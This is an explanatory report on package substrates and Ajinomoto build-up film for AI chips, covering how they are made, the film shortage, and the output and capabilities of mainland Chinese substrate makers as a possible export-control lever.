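# Chinese package substrates and build-up films, and their use as an export-control lever

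## What are a package substrate and its build-up film, and why do AI chips need so much of both?

A package substrate is the small multilayer board between a computer chip and the circuit board of the machine that uses it. It carries signals and power between them and gives the brittle silicon a stiff base. Every high-end AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models, sits on one. A thin resin film insulates the substrate's copper layers from each other. The Japanese seasoning maker Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of this film under the name Ajinomoto Build-up Film, or ABF.

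The United States and some of its allies already restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. A government, or a supplier acting alone, might also slow China's production of AI chips by withholding substrates or build-up film. Whether that would work depends largely on how much of either China can make for itself, which depends in turn on how hard they are to make.

### What the board does

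A large processor needs a substrate because its contacts are too close together to connect directly to a circuit board. They sit roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, while those on the board are closer to a millimetre apart. The substrate spreads the chip's connections out to the board's wider spacing through several layers of copper wiring, joined by small copper-filled holes (vias). The same copper has to deliver hundreds of amperes to a big accelerator. The substrate also takes the mechanical strain that arises because a circuit board expands much more than silicon when heated. If the substrate bends under that strain (warpage), contacts near the corners can fail.

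Simple chips need only simple substrates. A memory chip usually lies face up, and fine gold wires connect it to a board with two to four copper layers. A phone processor lies face down on solder bumps, an arrangement called flip-chip, but its substrate is still small and thin, commonly has two to five copper layers, and is insulated with resin-soaked glass cloth.

The flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA) substrate is the large type that goes under CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. The chip again lies face down, and a grid of solder balls on the underside connects the package to the circuit board. The core, at the centre of the substrate, is a stiff glass-fibre laminate. The manufacturer adds thin layers of wiring to both sides of the core, and build-up film insulates these layers from one another. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, a trade blog on electronic materials, these films contain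 no woven glass and a laser can drill them, which makes very small vias practical.

Ajinomoto began looking for uses of its amino-acid chemistry outside food in the 1970s, and a CPU maker approached it in 1996, according to Ajinomoto Health & Nutrition's *Pioneering Amino Acid Technologies in Computers*. The usual insulation at the time was an ink, which attracted impurities and slowed production because it had to be applied and dried. A machine could press on a dry film in one step, with no drying. Ajinomoto launched its film, ABF, in 1999, as TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) recounts, and PC processors and game consoles were its main market long before AI chips were.

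### How a plant makes one

Substrate plants make many substrates on one large sheet, called a working panel, and cut them apart at the end. The panel measures 510 mm or more on a side, according to ULVAC (2016), a Japanese maker of vacuum equipment. Nearly every step treats all the substrates on the panel together.

The plant makes the core first. It drills holes through a copper-clad sheet of glass-fibre laminate, plates the hole walls with copper so that current can pass between the two faces, and plugs the remaining space with resin. It then forms a wiring pattern in the copper on each face, which gives a core with two copper layers. Some designs use a thicker core with four or more.

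The build-up film is applied next. It arrives as a layer of resin mixed with filler, between 10 and 100 μm thick (a micrometre, μm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). This layer lies between a 38 μm polyester carrier and a 16 μm polypropylene cover sheet, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog. The plant peels off the cover and presses the film onto both faces of the core, using heat and a vacuum so that no air stays trapped underneath. The resin softens and fills the gaps between the copper lines, according to the same blog, and baking then hardens it. Both faces get film in every round because an uneven stack would bend as it cooled.

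A carbon dioxide laser then burns vias through the film to the copper pads below. The standard via in 2024 was 40 μm across, according to *DUV レーザーで半導体基板に世界最小の穴あけ加工を実現* (2024), a joint press release from Mitsubishi Electric, the University of Tokyo, Ajinomoto's film subsidiary and the laser company Spectronix. In research, the four partners drilled 3 μm holes with a deep-ultraviolet laser, which suggests that future wiring could be finer.

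The laser leaves resin residue in each via, and copper plated over it makes a bad joint or no joint at all. A step called desmear removes the residue in three baths. The first swells the resin, the second attacks it with permanganate, and the third neutralises what the permanganate leaves behind. I-Connect007's *Metallization for Semi-Additive Processing of Build-Up Dielectric Materials, Part I* follows one widely used grade of ABF through these baths and shows that they also change the texture of the film's surface, which needs the right roughness for the copper to hold on.

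Plain resin does not conduct, so electroplating cannot start on it directly. In the semi-additive process, the plant first puts the panel in a chemical bath that deposits a very thin seed layer of copper without an electric current (electroless plating). It then covers the seed layer with a light-sensitive resist, projects the wiring pattern onto it, and washes the resist away wherever copper should go. Electroplating builds up copper in the open channels and fills the vias. Finally, the plant strips the remaining resist and briefly etches the panel, which removes the seed layer between the lines but very little of the lines themselves.

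The extra steps keep the final etch brief. A conventional circuit-board plant starts with a full sheet of copper and etches away the unwanted parts. That copper is typically quarter-ounce grade or heavier, according to Altium, a circuit-design software company, which is at least about 9 μm thick. Etchant dissolves copper sideways as well as down, so a plant that etches through thick copper cannot make very narrow lines. Engineers measure the result as line width/spacing, the width of the finest copper line and of the gap beside it: 9/12 μm means lines 9 μm wide with 12 μm between them. A poster by AT&S, an Austrian company that makes both circuit boards and substrates, gives 40/40 μm for dense boards and 10/10 μm for substrates.

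One cycle of lamination, drilling, desmear and plating adds a layer of film and a layer of copper to each face of the panel. Manufacturers repeat the cycle to add more layers.

The industry's shorthand for a substrate gives the number of these rounds on each side of the core. A 9-2-9 substrate has nine build-up layers on each side of a two-layer core, so its layer count, the total number of copper layers, is 20, and it contains 18 layers of film. A 20-layer substrate with a four-layer core would be an 8-4-8, with only 16 layers of film, so layer count alone is only an approximate guide to film use.

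The rounds are also done one after another, so a bad via in the ninth round ruins the whole substrate, including the eight good rounds beneath it. This is one reason yield, the share of substrates started that pass final test, tends to fall as substrates get thicker and larger.

After the last round, the plant coats both faces with solder mask, a permanent protective layer with openings over the contacts. It covers the exposed copper with a surface finish, such as tin or a nickel-palladium-gold stack, to stop it oxidising, and places tiny solder balls on the pads that will meet the chip. It then cuts the panel into individual substrates, tests each one electrically and inspects it visually before shipping it to the packaging company that mounts the chip.

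### Why AI chips take so much

An AI accelerator package may hold several processor dies side by side with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the substrate has to extend beneath all of them. Adding dies therefore requires a larger substrate, with more layers to carry the extra connections.

A larger substrate area alone sharply reduces the number of substrates that fit on a panel. A working panel of 515 × 515 mm yields 270 substrates of 830 mm² each but only 20 of 10,000 mm², according to figures from the brokerage Meritz Securities reported in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026), an article for the South Korean business outlet Edaily.

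| | 830 mm² substrate | 10,000 mm² substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Panel area divided by substrate area | 319.5 | 26.5 |
| Substrates per panel, from Meritz | 270 | 20 |
| Share of the panel that becomes substrate | 84% | 75% |

The area of each substrate goes up 12-fold, but the number per panel goes down 13.5-fold because larger boards waste more of the panel. Some of the panel is lost whatever the board size, because machines need a bare border to grip and the saw needs a lane between neighbouring boards. The rest of the loss depends on how well the boards fit the panel's dimensions. If the small substrates are square, they measure about 28.8 mm on a side, and 289 of them (17 rows of 17) would fit on a panel with no borders or saw lanes. The reported 270 is close to that.

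A square substrate of 10,000 mm² measures 100 mm on a side. Five in a row take up 500 of the 515 mm, leaving 15 mm for two borders and four saw lanes. If each border needs 8 mm, only four fit in a row, and the count drops from 25 to 16. Meritz's figure of 20 would be consistent with a slightly oblong substrate. At 95 × 105 mm, for example, five fit one way and four the other, with room for the borders.

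The waste grows with substrate size. Song reports that the substrates for Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, should have three to five times the area of those in 2026 products. A square substrate of 30,000 mm², three times the larger case above, would be 173 mm on a side. Three in a row would need 520 mm, so the same panel would hold only four, and more than half of its area would be scrapped. The panel would hold six substrates of the same area if they measured 150 × 200 mm. Designers and substrate makers will presumably choose shapes and panel sizes to reduce the waste, but a panel of any given size will still hold fewer of the larger substrates.

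Extra layers multiply the effect. A plant laminates film across nearly the whole panel, including the parts it later throws away. Suppose that the small 830 mm² substrate is a 3-2-3, with six layers of film, and the large one is a 9-2-9, with 18. A panel of small substrates takes about 1.6 m² of film, or 59 cm² for each of the 270 substrates. A panel of large ones takes about 4.8 m², or 0.24 m² for each of the 20. Each large substrate therefore uses 40 times as much film as a small one, nearly the area of four sheets of A4 paper. These layer counts are illustrative, and the calculation ignores boards that fail, which would raise the figure for the large substrate further.

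Machine time also grows with the number of rounds. Nine rounds need three times as many passes through the laminators, laser drills and plating lines as three, so a plant that switches to taller boards finishes fewer panels with the same equipment. This may be why the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES has shifted its focus from resin to machinery. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, identifies equipment as the bottleneck as of September.

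### One film supplier, and a shortage

Ajinomoto says it has more than 95% of the market for insulating film for high-performance semiconductors, according to GII Research's *ABF Ajinomoto Build-up Film Global Market Share*. Film is scarce in 2026. Song reported in August that Ajinomoto's lines were running at virtually full capacity and that the company had decided to prioritize AI and other high-specification grades. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that the company had also told substrate makers to expect a 30% price rise from the third quarter. Ajinomoto's next plant, in Gifu Prefecture, will not start up until 2032.

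Ajinomoto may be "full" only at its current staffing, though, since it can still raise output by moving from one shift to several, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). Its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, expects to keep up with demand until 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Separately, finished substrates are in short supply. According to Wang (2026), in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*, Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies have locked in capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

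Chinese chip designers thus depend on foreign suppliers in two ways. They need finished FC-BGA substrates, and most of the capacity and skill to make those is in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Substrate makers inside and outside China also need build-up film, and China's self-sufficiency in that material is below 5%, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). A new substrate plant in Shenzhen reduces China's dependence on foreign substrates but, as long as it uses ABF, increases its dependence on foreign film.

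## Who makes flip-chip substrates in mainland China, and how much do they make?

Taiwanese groups own two of the three largest makers of FC-BGA substrates in mainland China, and Austria's AT&S owns the other. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that the three makers together had 58.7% of the mainland market by revenue in 2025. No mainland-owned company had a share as high as 12.5%.

The ranking comes from a June 2026 application to list shares in Hong Kong. The industry chapter calls the applicant only "the Company" and identifies its rivals by letter, but the chapter *History, Development and Corporate Structure* gives the applicant's name, Qunce Technology, and its origins in Suzhou. Qunce lists the Taiwanese substrate maker Unimicron among its controlling shareholders.

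Frost & Sullivan describes the second-ranked company as the subsidiary of an interconnect maker founded in 1987 and listed in Vienna, which fits AT&S. It describes the third as a substrate specialist founded in 2019 whose parent is a listed circuit-board company. That fits Leading Interconnect Semiconductor, the Shenzhen subsidiary of Taiwan's Zhen Ding Technology. Leading Interconnect, which is also applying to list in Hong Kong, reported FC-BGA sales of RMB 966.6 million for 2025. That is 12.6% of the RMB 7.7 billion market, and rounding in the market figure can explain the difference from the third company's 12.5%. Leading Interconnect's total revenue of RMB 2,828.6 million also matches the third company's 10.3% share of the RMB 27.5 billion market for substrates of all types.

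| Maker | Owner | FC-BGA sites | Share of mainland FC-BGA market, 2025 | FC-BGA revenue, RMB million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qunce Technology | Unimicron (Taiwan) | Suzhou, Huangshi | 25.3% | 1,954 |
| AT&S subsidiary | AT&S (Austria) | Chongqing | 20.9% | about 1,610 |
| Leading Interconnect | Zhen Ding (Taiwan) | Shenzhen | 12.5% | 967 |
| All others | Various | Various | 41.3% | about 3,180 |

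The revenues of Qunce and Leading Interconnect are the companies' own figures. The other two are simply the share multiplied by RMB 7.7 billion.

### Qunce Technology

Unimicron set up Qunce Technology in June 2005. Qunce says it began making substrates in 2008, started volume production of FC-BGA substrates in 2020, and opened a third plant in Suzhou in 2024. Its site in Huangshi, in central China, does the early production steps for the Suzhou plants.

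Qunce sold 17.2 million FC-BGA substrates in 2025, 16% more than the year before, but revenue from them fell about 1% because the average price dropped 15% to RMB 113.50. In the first four months of 2026 it sold 7.6 million, 92.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Qunce also resells some finished substrates that it buys from Unimicron's other plants, so its sales may include substrates made outside the mainland.

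Qunce's average price of RMB 113.50 per board gives a rough idea of how many of those boards could be large enough for an AI accelerator. Leading Interconnect, which reports its volume in panels, earned about RMB 7,840 per panel in 2025. If a panel at that price yields 20 boards of 10,000 mm², as in the Meritz example, each board is worth about RMB 390. At most about three in ten of the boards Qunce sold could have cost that much or more, or its average price would have been higher. The real share is probably much lower, because the other boards also brought in revenue and large boards have extra layers that raise their price.

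Most of Qunce's customers are packaging companies in mainland China, and the five largest brought in 74.3% of its revenue in 2025. Some of its customers, or the companies they supply, are on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Qunce's lawyers found no breach of sanctions law in those sales. Some companies further down the supply chain have paid deposits to reserve capacity. Qunce held RMB 3.1 billion of refundable deposits at the end of 2025, equal to more than a year and a half of its FC-BGA revenue.

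Qunce plans to spend part of the listing proceeds on a new plant in Kunshan, near Suzhou, with 46,000 m² of production space, and on machinery for its existing sites. It expects these projects to add around 200 million FC-BGA substrates a year from 2028 to 2030. That number is hard to believe, because it is nearly 12 times what Qunce sold in 2025. At the 2025 average price, it would bring in RMB 22.7 billion, almost as much as Frost & Sullivan forecasts for the whole mainland market in 2030. Qunce plans to buy three sets of copper-plating equipment and 109 sets of other machines from 2027 to 2029. The 200 million figure may be a mistake for 20 million, which would roughly double present output.

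### Leading Interconnect

Leading Interconnect has grown much faster, from almost nothing.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-BGA revenue, RMB million | 128.2 | 538.4 | 966.6 | 371.5 |
| FC-BGA panels sold | 12,706 | 68,314 | 123,315 | 47,233 |
| FC-BGA share of total revenue | 10.8% | 26.2% | 34.2% | 40.2% |

The company's revenue from AI and high-performance computing, a category that includes processors for ordinary servers, rose from RMB 26.9 million in 2023 to RMB 716.2 million in 2025. It made a profit in early 2026 after three years of losses.

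The company claims to have the largest FC-BGA factory in mainland China by installed capacity, at 1.05 million panels a year. It measures capacity at the stage where it adds build-up layers, and appears to count a panel once for each round, so this figure is not comparable with the 123,315 panels it sold. By the same measure, the plant's output in 2025 was 727,000 panels, about six for every panel sold. The same caution applies to the company's claim that the Shenzhen site could handle 3.36 million panels a year if fully equipped.

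Leading Interconnect says its customers include the world's five largest contract packaging companies, and one customer accounted for 36.4% of revenue in 2025. Customers incorporated in the mainland brought in 56.7% of revenue, those in Taiwan 38.2% and those elsewhere 5.1%. These percentages cover all its products, not just FC-BGA substrates. A customer's place of incorporation may also differ from where the chip ends up, since a Taiwanese packaging company can mount a chip for a mainland designer.

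The company broke ground in September 2026 on a much larger project that will add four factories in Shenzhen's Bao'an district, according to DIGITIMES's *Leading Interconnect Semiconductor starts Shenzhen advanced packaging substrate plant* (2026). The investment should come to at least RMB 12 billion. By comparison, all the plant, equipment, land rights and intangible assets on its books at the end of March had cost RMB 8.8 billion.

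Leading Interconnect says it can build a substrate plant in the mainland and start mass production within two to two and a half years, compared with about five years for a similar plant elsewhere. On that schedule, the first of the new factories would start mass production between late 2028 and early 2029. The share sale would presumably help pay for them. Zhen Ding's board approved the listing plan in April, I-Connect007 reported.

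### AT&S in Chongqing

AT&S makes substrates in Chongqing for processors used in computers, data centres, cars and AI, and says the plant serves the global market. It had already started series production there when it announced that full capacity would be available in early 2024. The 20.9% share given by Frost & Sullivan implies FC-BGA revenue of about RMB 1.6 billion in 2025.

AT&S is expanding its Chongqing plant again for a single large AI customer, which it has not named, according to Evertiq's *AT&S expands AI substrate capacity in Chongqing* (2026). The expansion will cost in the high double-digit millions (AT&S reports in euros), all of it covered by long-term customer agreements. AT&S expects the expansion to add a similar amount to operating profit in the 2026/27 financial year alone. Few factory investments pay for themselves that quickly, which fits the shortage of finished substrates.

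AT&S's output is the hardest to classify when counting Chinese supply. A substrate made in Chongqing may go under a chip for a Chinese or an American customer, and there is no way to tell which without the customer's name.

### The mainland-owned makers

Shennan Circuits is the largest substrate maker in the mainland across all substrate types. The leader in Frost & Sullivan's ranking for all types is a Shenzhen-listed company, founded in 1984, that makes circuit boards and substrates and assembles electronics, a description that fits Shennan. Its 15.1% share is worth about RMB 4.2 billion.

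Shennan, China's biggest domestic substrate company, does not appear among the top three in FC-BGA substrates, so its revenue from them was below about RMB 960 million. It is also outside the top three for the smaller flip-chip boards used under phone processors, so its revenue from those was below about RMB 1.1 billion. At least half of its substrate revenue therefore came from other types, such as the simple boards under memory chips and sensors, which are not used under AI accelerators.

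Shenzhen Fastprint Circuit Tech, which some English-language reports call Xingsen, announced a RMB 6 billion plant in Guangzhou that would make 20 million FC-BGA substrates a month, mostly for domestic customers, according to Tang (2022), in *Fastprint Aims to Meet Chinese Demand for Chip Packaging Substrates*. A second site, in Zhuhai, was due to start mass production first, and Guangzhou was due to start trial production a quarter later, according to PCD&F's *Xingsen Technology Building FCBGA Production Facility*. Samsung already bought other substrates from Fastprint, according to Yicai Global's *Fastprint Circuit Soars on Plan for USD436 Million Guangzhou IC Substrate Plant*.

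Fastprint's Guangzhou plant cannot have been shipping anywhere near its planned 20 million substrates a month in 2025. That rate is 240 million a year, about 14 times what the market leader sold in 2025. Fastprint was outside the top three that year, so it earned less than RMB 960 million from FC-BGA substrates. At Qunce's average price, that would be at most 8.5 million substrates, or less than two weeks of the planned output. Fastprint's substrates may be cheaper, but to sell 240 million within that revenue, it would have had to charge about RMB 4 each.

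Fastprint is nonetheless raising more money. Its *2026 Plan for Issuance of A-Shares to Specific Targets* (2026) provides for the sale of up to RMB 3.9 billion of new shares to no more than 35 investors. The proceeds would fund working capital and two kinds of substrate project.

Chen reported in the trade outlet JW Insights that Zhuhai Access Semiconductor, founded in 2006, had broken ground on a RMB 2.15 billion FC-BGA plant in Nantong, north of Shanghai. At full capacity the plant would make about 480,000 substrates a year and bring in RMB 1.2 billion. That is RMB 2,500 each, about 22 times Qunce's average price, so the 480,000 are probably whole panels rather than individual substrates. Access was outside the top three in 2025, so its FC-BGA revenue was still below the Nantong target.

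Anhui Splendid Technology, a newer entrant, started up in 2023 with support from the city of Guangde and makes substrates for chips such as CPUs, according to China Daily's *Anhui firm breaks foreign monopoly in IC substrates*. It is unclear whether the company sells FC-BGA substrates in any quantity.

These four may not account for all of the RMB 3.2 billion outside the top three. No company below the top three can have more than 12.5% of the market, so there must be at least four such suppliers, and some of them may be foreign-owned too.

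### Two sizes for one market

Qunce and Leading Interconnect both rely on market figures that Frost & Sullivan produced for their listing applications. Qunce paid RMB 600,000 for its report. The estimates deserve some suspicion, because they are inconsistent with each other and because a company that wants to sell shares benefits if its market and market share look large.

According to Qunce's application, the mainland FC-BGA market was worth RMB 7.7 billion in 2025. Leading Interconnect's application gives no mainland total but puts the market outside the mainland at US$6.4 billion, or about 82% of the world total. That implies a world total of about US$7.8 billion, of which the mainland's 18% is about US$1.4 billion.

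Neither exchange rates nor rounding explains the difference. The two applications also give the 2025 world market for all substrates, as RMB 105.8 billion and US$14.9 billion, which implies a rate of RMB 7.10 to the dollar, normal for that year. At that rate, US$1.4 billion is about RMB 10 billion, 30% more than Qunce's figure. Rounding in the published numbers could change the converted figure by only a few hundred million RMB.

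The most likely explanation is that one figure measures what mainland plants make and the other what mainland customers buy. Leading Interconnect's application describes the split between the mainland and the rest of the world as a division of demand. Qunce's ranking compares the revenues of mainland makers and includes all of Leading Interconnect's FC-BGA sales, including any to customers abroad. If the RMB 7.7 billion is the sum of those makers' revenues, mainland customers bought about RMB 10 billion of FC-BGA substrates in 2025, while mainland plants sold RMB 7.7 billion.

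The forecasts are also consistent with Qunce's figure measuring output and the mainland figure behind Leading Interconnect's application measuring demand. Qunce's figure grows about 25% a year, to RMB 23.9 billion in 2030, while the other grows 13.3% a year, to roughly RMB 19 billion at the same exchange rate. Output would grow faster than demand if all the planned factories opened. But Qunce's application calls the RMB 7.7 billion a "market size" and attributes its growth largely to demand from AI servers, so the two figures may be inconsistent estimates of the same thing.

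### State support

National policy names substrates as a product China should make itself. The government's 2025–2026 action plan for electronics manufacturing supports innovation in integrated circuits and coordination along the supply chain. A separate notice on tax relief for 2025 lists substrates among the key raw materials for integrated circuits, so qualifying makers can claim the relief.

Local governments are more directly involved with the factories. Fastprint signed an agreement with the Guangzhou Economic and Technological Development Zone for an earlier substrate plant, Yicai Global reported. Guangde had built up a cluster of circuit-board companies before it helped launch Anhui Splendid, and it set up an online platform where the companies coordinate orders and share equipment, according to China Daily.

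Chinese policy also rewards foreign-owned makers for producing in the mainland. Qunce Technology, which has a Taiwanese parent, says it has been a National High-Tech Enterprise since 2012. Companies with that status can pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of the standard 25%. Qunce's 2025 tax bill was RMB 116.3 million on a pre-tax profit of RMB 762.8 million, an effective rate of 15.2%. At the standard rate, it would have paid about RMB 74 million more.

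### Made in China or owned in China?

How self-sufficient China looks depends on whether plants are counted by location or ownership. A mainland-located plant is any plant on mainland soil, while a mainland-owned plant belongs to a company controlled from the mainland. If the RMB 7.7 billion is output and the RMB 10 billion is demand, the 2025 figures give three quite different estimates of self-sufficiency.

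| What counts as Chinese supply | RMB billion | Share of mainland demand |
|---|---|---|
| All FC-BGA output of mainland-located plants | 7.7 | 77% |
| The same, without AT&S's output and 43% of Leading Interconnect's | 5.7 | 57% |
| Output of mainland-owned makers, at most | 3.2 | 32% |

The middle row makes a rough allowance for exports. It assumes that AT&S exports everything it makes, which is probably an overestimate, and that Leading Interconnect's FC-BGA sales split between the mainland and other markets in the same proportions as its total revenue. It does not deduct exports by Qunce, which sold RMB 358.4 million of goods to the rest of the Unimicron group in 2025. The last row is a ceiling because it counts every maker outside the top three as mainland-owned, and the true figure could be much lower. It would still be a ceiling if the RMB 7.7 billion turns out to measure demand, because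 the "others" would then include imports.

Kang Liang, the chairman of Anhui Splendid, put China's domestic supply rate for substrates even lower, at below 5%, according to China Daily. Shennan alone had 15.1% of the mainland market for all substrates in 2025, so his figure must be out of date or refer only to advanced types.

The country where a plant is located has physical control of it. A foreign government can block shipments of finished boards from Taiwan, but not truck deliveries from Suzhou to a packaging plant in the next province. The machines and trained staff in China would also still be there if relations with the parent company broke down. Qunce alone has more than 500 people in research and development.

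As owners, Unimicron, Zhen Ding and AT&S can choose which customers get scarce capacity, where to install the next line and which production methods to share with their Chinese subsidiaries. Their home governments can pressure them or regulate them directly in ways that would not work on Shennan or Fastprint. Qunce credits its technical strength largely to its parent, Unimicron, which has made substrates since 1997. A break with Unimicron would probably hurt Qunce's future products before its current ones.

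Under an agreement that accompanies Qunce's listing, Unimicron's other companies will stop selling substrates to customers established in mainland China, with some exceptions. Qunce's plants would take over any affected orders that Unimicron now fills from Taiwan. China would then make more of its own substrates, but a Taiwanese company would still control the plants.

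## How do Chinese substrates compare in layer count, size and line width?

The best substrates that makers in mainland China say they can produce are close to what the largest AI accelerators of 2026 need. Leading Interconnect, a Taiwanese-owned maker in Shenzhen, says it can mass-produce boards 100 mm square with 24 or more copper layers. The mainland-owned makers are less advanced. Shennan Circuits has reached 22 layers, and Fastprint has yet to make FC-BGA substrates in large volume. These are claims about what a plant can make, and the boards that Leading Interconnect ships probably average about 14 layers.

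### What the makers claim

Companies tend to publish figures for volume production, customer samples and development work side by side. The table separates them.

| Maker | Measure | Volume production, as claimed | Samples or validation | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Interconnect (Taiwanese-owned) | Layer count | Up to 26 | 28 or more | 30 or more |
| | Body size | 100 × 100 mm with 24 or more layers | 138 × 138 mm | Over 150 mm on a side |
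| | Line width/spacing | 9/12 μm | 8/8 μm | – |
| | Via diameter | 40 μm | – | – |
| Shennan Circuits (mainland-owned) | Layer count | Up to 22 | 24 or more | 24 or more |
| Fastprint (mainland-owned) | Layer count and size | None in large volume | Growing share of large, many-layered boards | – |

Leading Interconnect's highest layer count in production is 26 and its largest size is 120 × 120 mm, but these figures come from different substrates. The combination it claims to mass-produce is 100 × 100 mm with 24 or more layers. Its substrates for AI and server processors start at eight layers and 35 mm on a side, and those for PCs and cars have 6 to 16 layers. All its FC-BGA substrates use ABF, so these figures don't show what a Chinese film could support.

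The company also says it was the first in the mainland to pass certification for an FC-BGA substrate that supports 2 nm chips. However, "2 nm" refers to the generation of transistors on the chip, while the demands on the substrate depend on the number and spacing of the chip's contacts. Its claim to be the first in the mainland to mass-produce substrates for packages with 11 or more chips is more informative. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have ten (two processor dies and eight memory stacks). Those ten chips share an interposer, a thin layer that carries the finest wiring between them, so adding chips tends to require a larger and flatter substrate more than finer lines.

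Shennan's Guangzhou plant was mass-producing boards with up to 22 layers, up from 20 in August 2025, and developing and sampling boards with 24 or more, according to SMM's *Shennan Circuits Reports Strong PCB, Packaging Substrate Business Growth & Project Progress* (2026), a report on the company's May investor briefing. In August 2025, the plant was sampling boards with 22 to 26 layers. Slow customer qualification was keeping it from running at full capacity that year.

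Fastprint (兴森科技) says in its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), that its FC-BGA project has the technology, capacity and yield for volume production. But it also says the project is not yet producing in large volumes, and that this is why its whole substrate business has a negative gross margin. The project cost RMB 329 million to run in the first half of 2026, and Fastprint had invested RMB 3.04 billion in the Guangzhou site by the end of June. Sample orders grew sharply, and large boards with many layers made up a rising share of them. So customers are interested, but they are still mainly testing more than four years after Fastprint announced the plant.

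The best clue to the layer count of Zhuhai Access's boards is the price implied by its Nantong plan, about RMB 2,500, probably for a whole panel. Leading Interconnect earned RMB 7,839 per FC-BGA panel in 2025 and RMB 1,424 per panel of the simpler flip-chip boards for phones. If Access's panels are a similar size, it was planning FC-BGA boards with few layers, far fewer than in the boards under AI accelerators. However, the plan is several years old, and Access may have raised its aims since.

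### Measured against leading accelerators

Unimicron, AT&S and two Japanese companies, Ibiden and Shinko, are among the leading substrate makers. They build substrates to their customers' designs, so the clearest dates come from the chips mounted on them. Intel, which buys from all four, gave unusually full details of Ponte Vecchio, an accelerator it put on sale in January 2023. Its substrate has 24 layers in an 11-2-11 arrangement and measures 77.5 × 62.5 mm.

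Nvidia's boards are harder to date this way, but TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that packages Nvidia's accelerators, has published the substrate sizes it is planning for.

| Board | Date | Layer count | Body size | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | On sale January 2023 | 24 | 77.5 × 62.5 mm | 4,844 mm² |
| TSMC's large package | Planned for about 2026 | – | 100 × 100 mm | 10,000 mm² |
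| TSMC's next size up | Planned for 2027 | – | 120 × 150 mm | 18,000 mm² |
| Leading Interconnect, production claim | 2026 | 24 or more | 100 × 100 mm | 10,000 mm² |
| Leading Interconnect, in validation | 2026 | 28 or more | 138 × 138 mm | 19,044 mm² |

The board sizes Leading Interconnect claims are close to TSMC's package sizes. Its production board has the same area as the 2026 package, and its validation board has slightly more area than the 2027 package. However, a 138 mm square board cannot directly replace one that is 150 mm long.

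A 150 mm square substrate, with an area of 22,500 mm², may be too small for Nvidia's 2028 Feynman generation. On Song's figures, Feynman substrates would measure at least 30,000 mm² if the 2026 substrate measures 10,000 mm². Leading Interconnect says its substrates in development will exceed 150 mm on a side but does not say by how much.

Large boards are still new for some established makers too. In May 2026, South Korea's LG Innotek showed two samples of large-area FC-BGA boards, both in development, at a packaging conference, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Innotek Unveils Large-Area FC-BGA at Global Semiconductor Packaging Conference*.

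The makers differ less in line width. Leading Interconnect's 9 μm lines and 12 μm gaps total 21 μm, compared with 20 μm for the 10 μm lines and 10 μm gaps on the AT&S poster. Leading Interconnect's 40 μm vias match the 2024 standard. Shinko's i-THOP substrate has much finer lines, at 2 μm, in thin-film layers on top of ordinary build-up layers. i-THOP competes partly with interposers, and an accelerator with a separate interposer does not need such fine lines in its substrate.

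None of this shows that Nvidia would accept a board from a mainland plant. An October report in DIGITIMES's *News tagged FC-BGA* (2026) lists Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but not the mainland, as places where Nvidia has begun reserving advanced substrate capacity, partly by paying suppliers in advance.

### Why each further layer is hard

A maker adds layers by repeating the same steps, but the errors build up, and alignment is one of the tightest limits. Leading Interconnect can put a 40 μm via on a 60 μm pad, which leaves a 10 μm rim of copper around the via. It gives its alignment accuracy as ±10 μm. A via that is off by the full 10 μm just touches the edge of its pad, and any further error puts part of the via on bare resin.

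If a 510 mm panel shrinks by only 0.004% as the film hardens, pads at its edge, 255 mm from the centre, move by 10 μm. Drilling and exposure machines can measure marks on the panel and rescale the pattern to fit. This works well for even shrinkage but less well when one corner has stretched and another has shrunk. Each lamination reheats the panel and can add more of this uneven distortion.

Stacking vias is also difficult. The shortest path down through a substrate is a straight column of vias, each on top of the last, and an 11-2-11 substrate can have 11 of them on each side of the core. The plating bath has to fill each via almost level with the surrounding copper, because a dip in one leaves a poor base for the next. Resin also expands more than copper, so it pulls on the whole column each time the package warms up. A designer can offset the vias to spread the strain, but this takes up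 space that the wiring needs.

The surface also has to stay flat. Laminated film tends to sit slightly lower where there is little copper and higher where there is a lot. After several layers, the unevenness can blur parts of the next wiring pattern, because a machine that prints 9 μm lines has a shallow range of sharp focus. The finished board then has to meet all of the chip's contacts at once. Leading Interconnect's largest boards do this with more than 30,000 tiny solder balls, and the company expects more than 100,000 on the next generation.

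The whole board bends under stress because the core, film and copper expand at different rates and the film shrinks as it hardens. Equal numbers of layers on both sides cancel much of the stress, but some remains because the wiring patterns on the two sides differ. Leading Interconnect says it keeps warpage within 0.1% by using low-expansion materials, a stiff symmetrical stack and careful heating. If that percentage is the height of the bow divided by the length of a side, a 100 mm board can bow by up to 0.1 mm, about the distance between neighbouring contacts on a chip.

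Larger boards make this much harder. For a gentle, even curve, the height of the bow is roughly

bow = curvature × length² ÷ 8

At the same curvature, a 138 mm board bows 1.9 times as much as a 100 mm board. It has to be 28% less curved to keep the bow within 0.1% of its length, and 47% less curved to keep it at 0.1 mm. A 0.1 mm bow need not ruin the package, because if the chip assembly covers only the middle 50 mm of a 100 mm board, the bow across that part is a quarter as large, or 0.025 mm.

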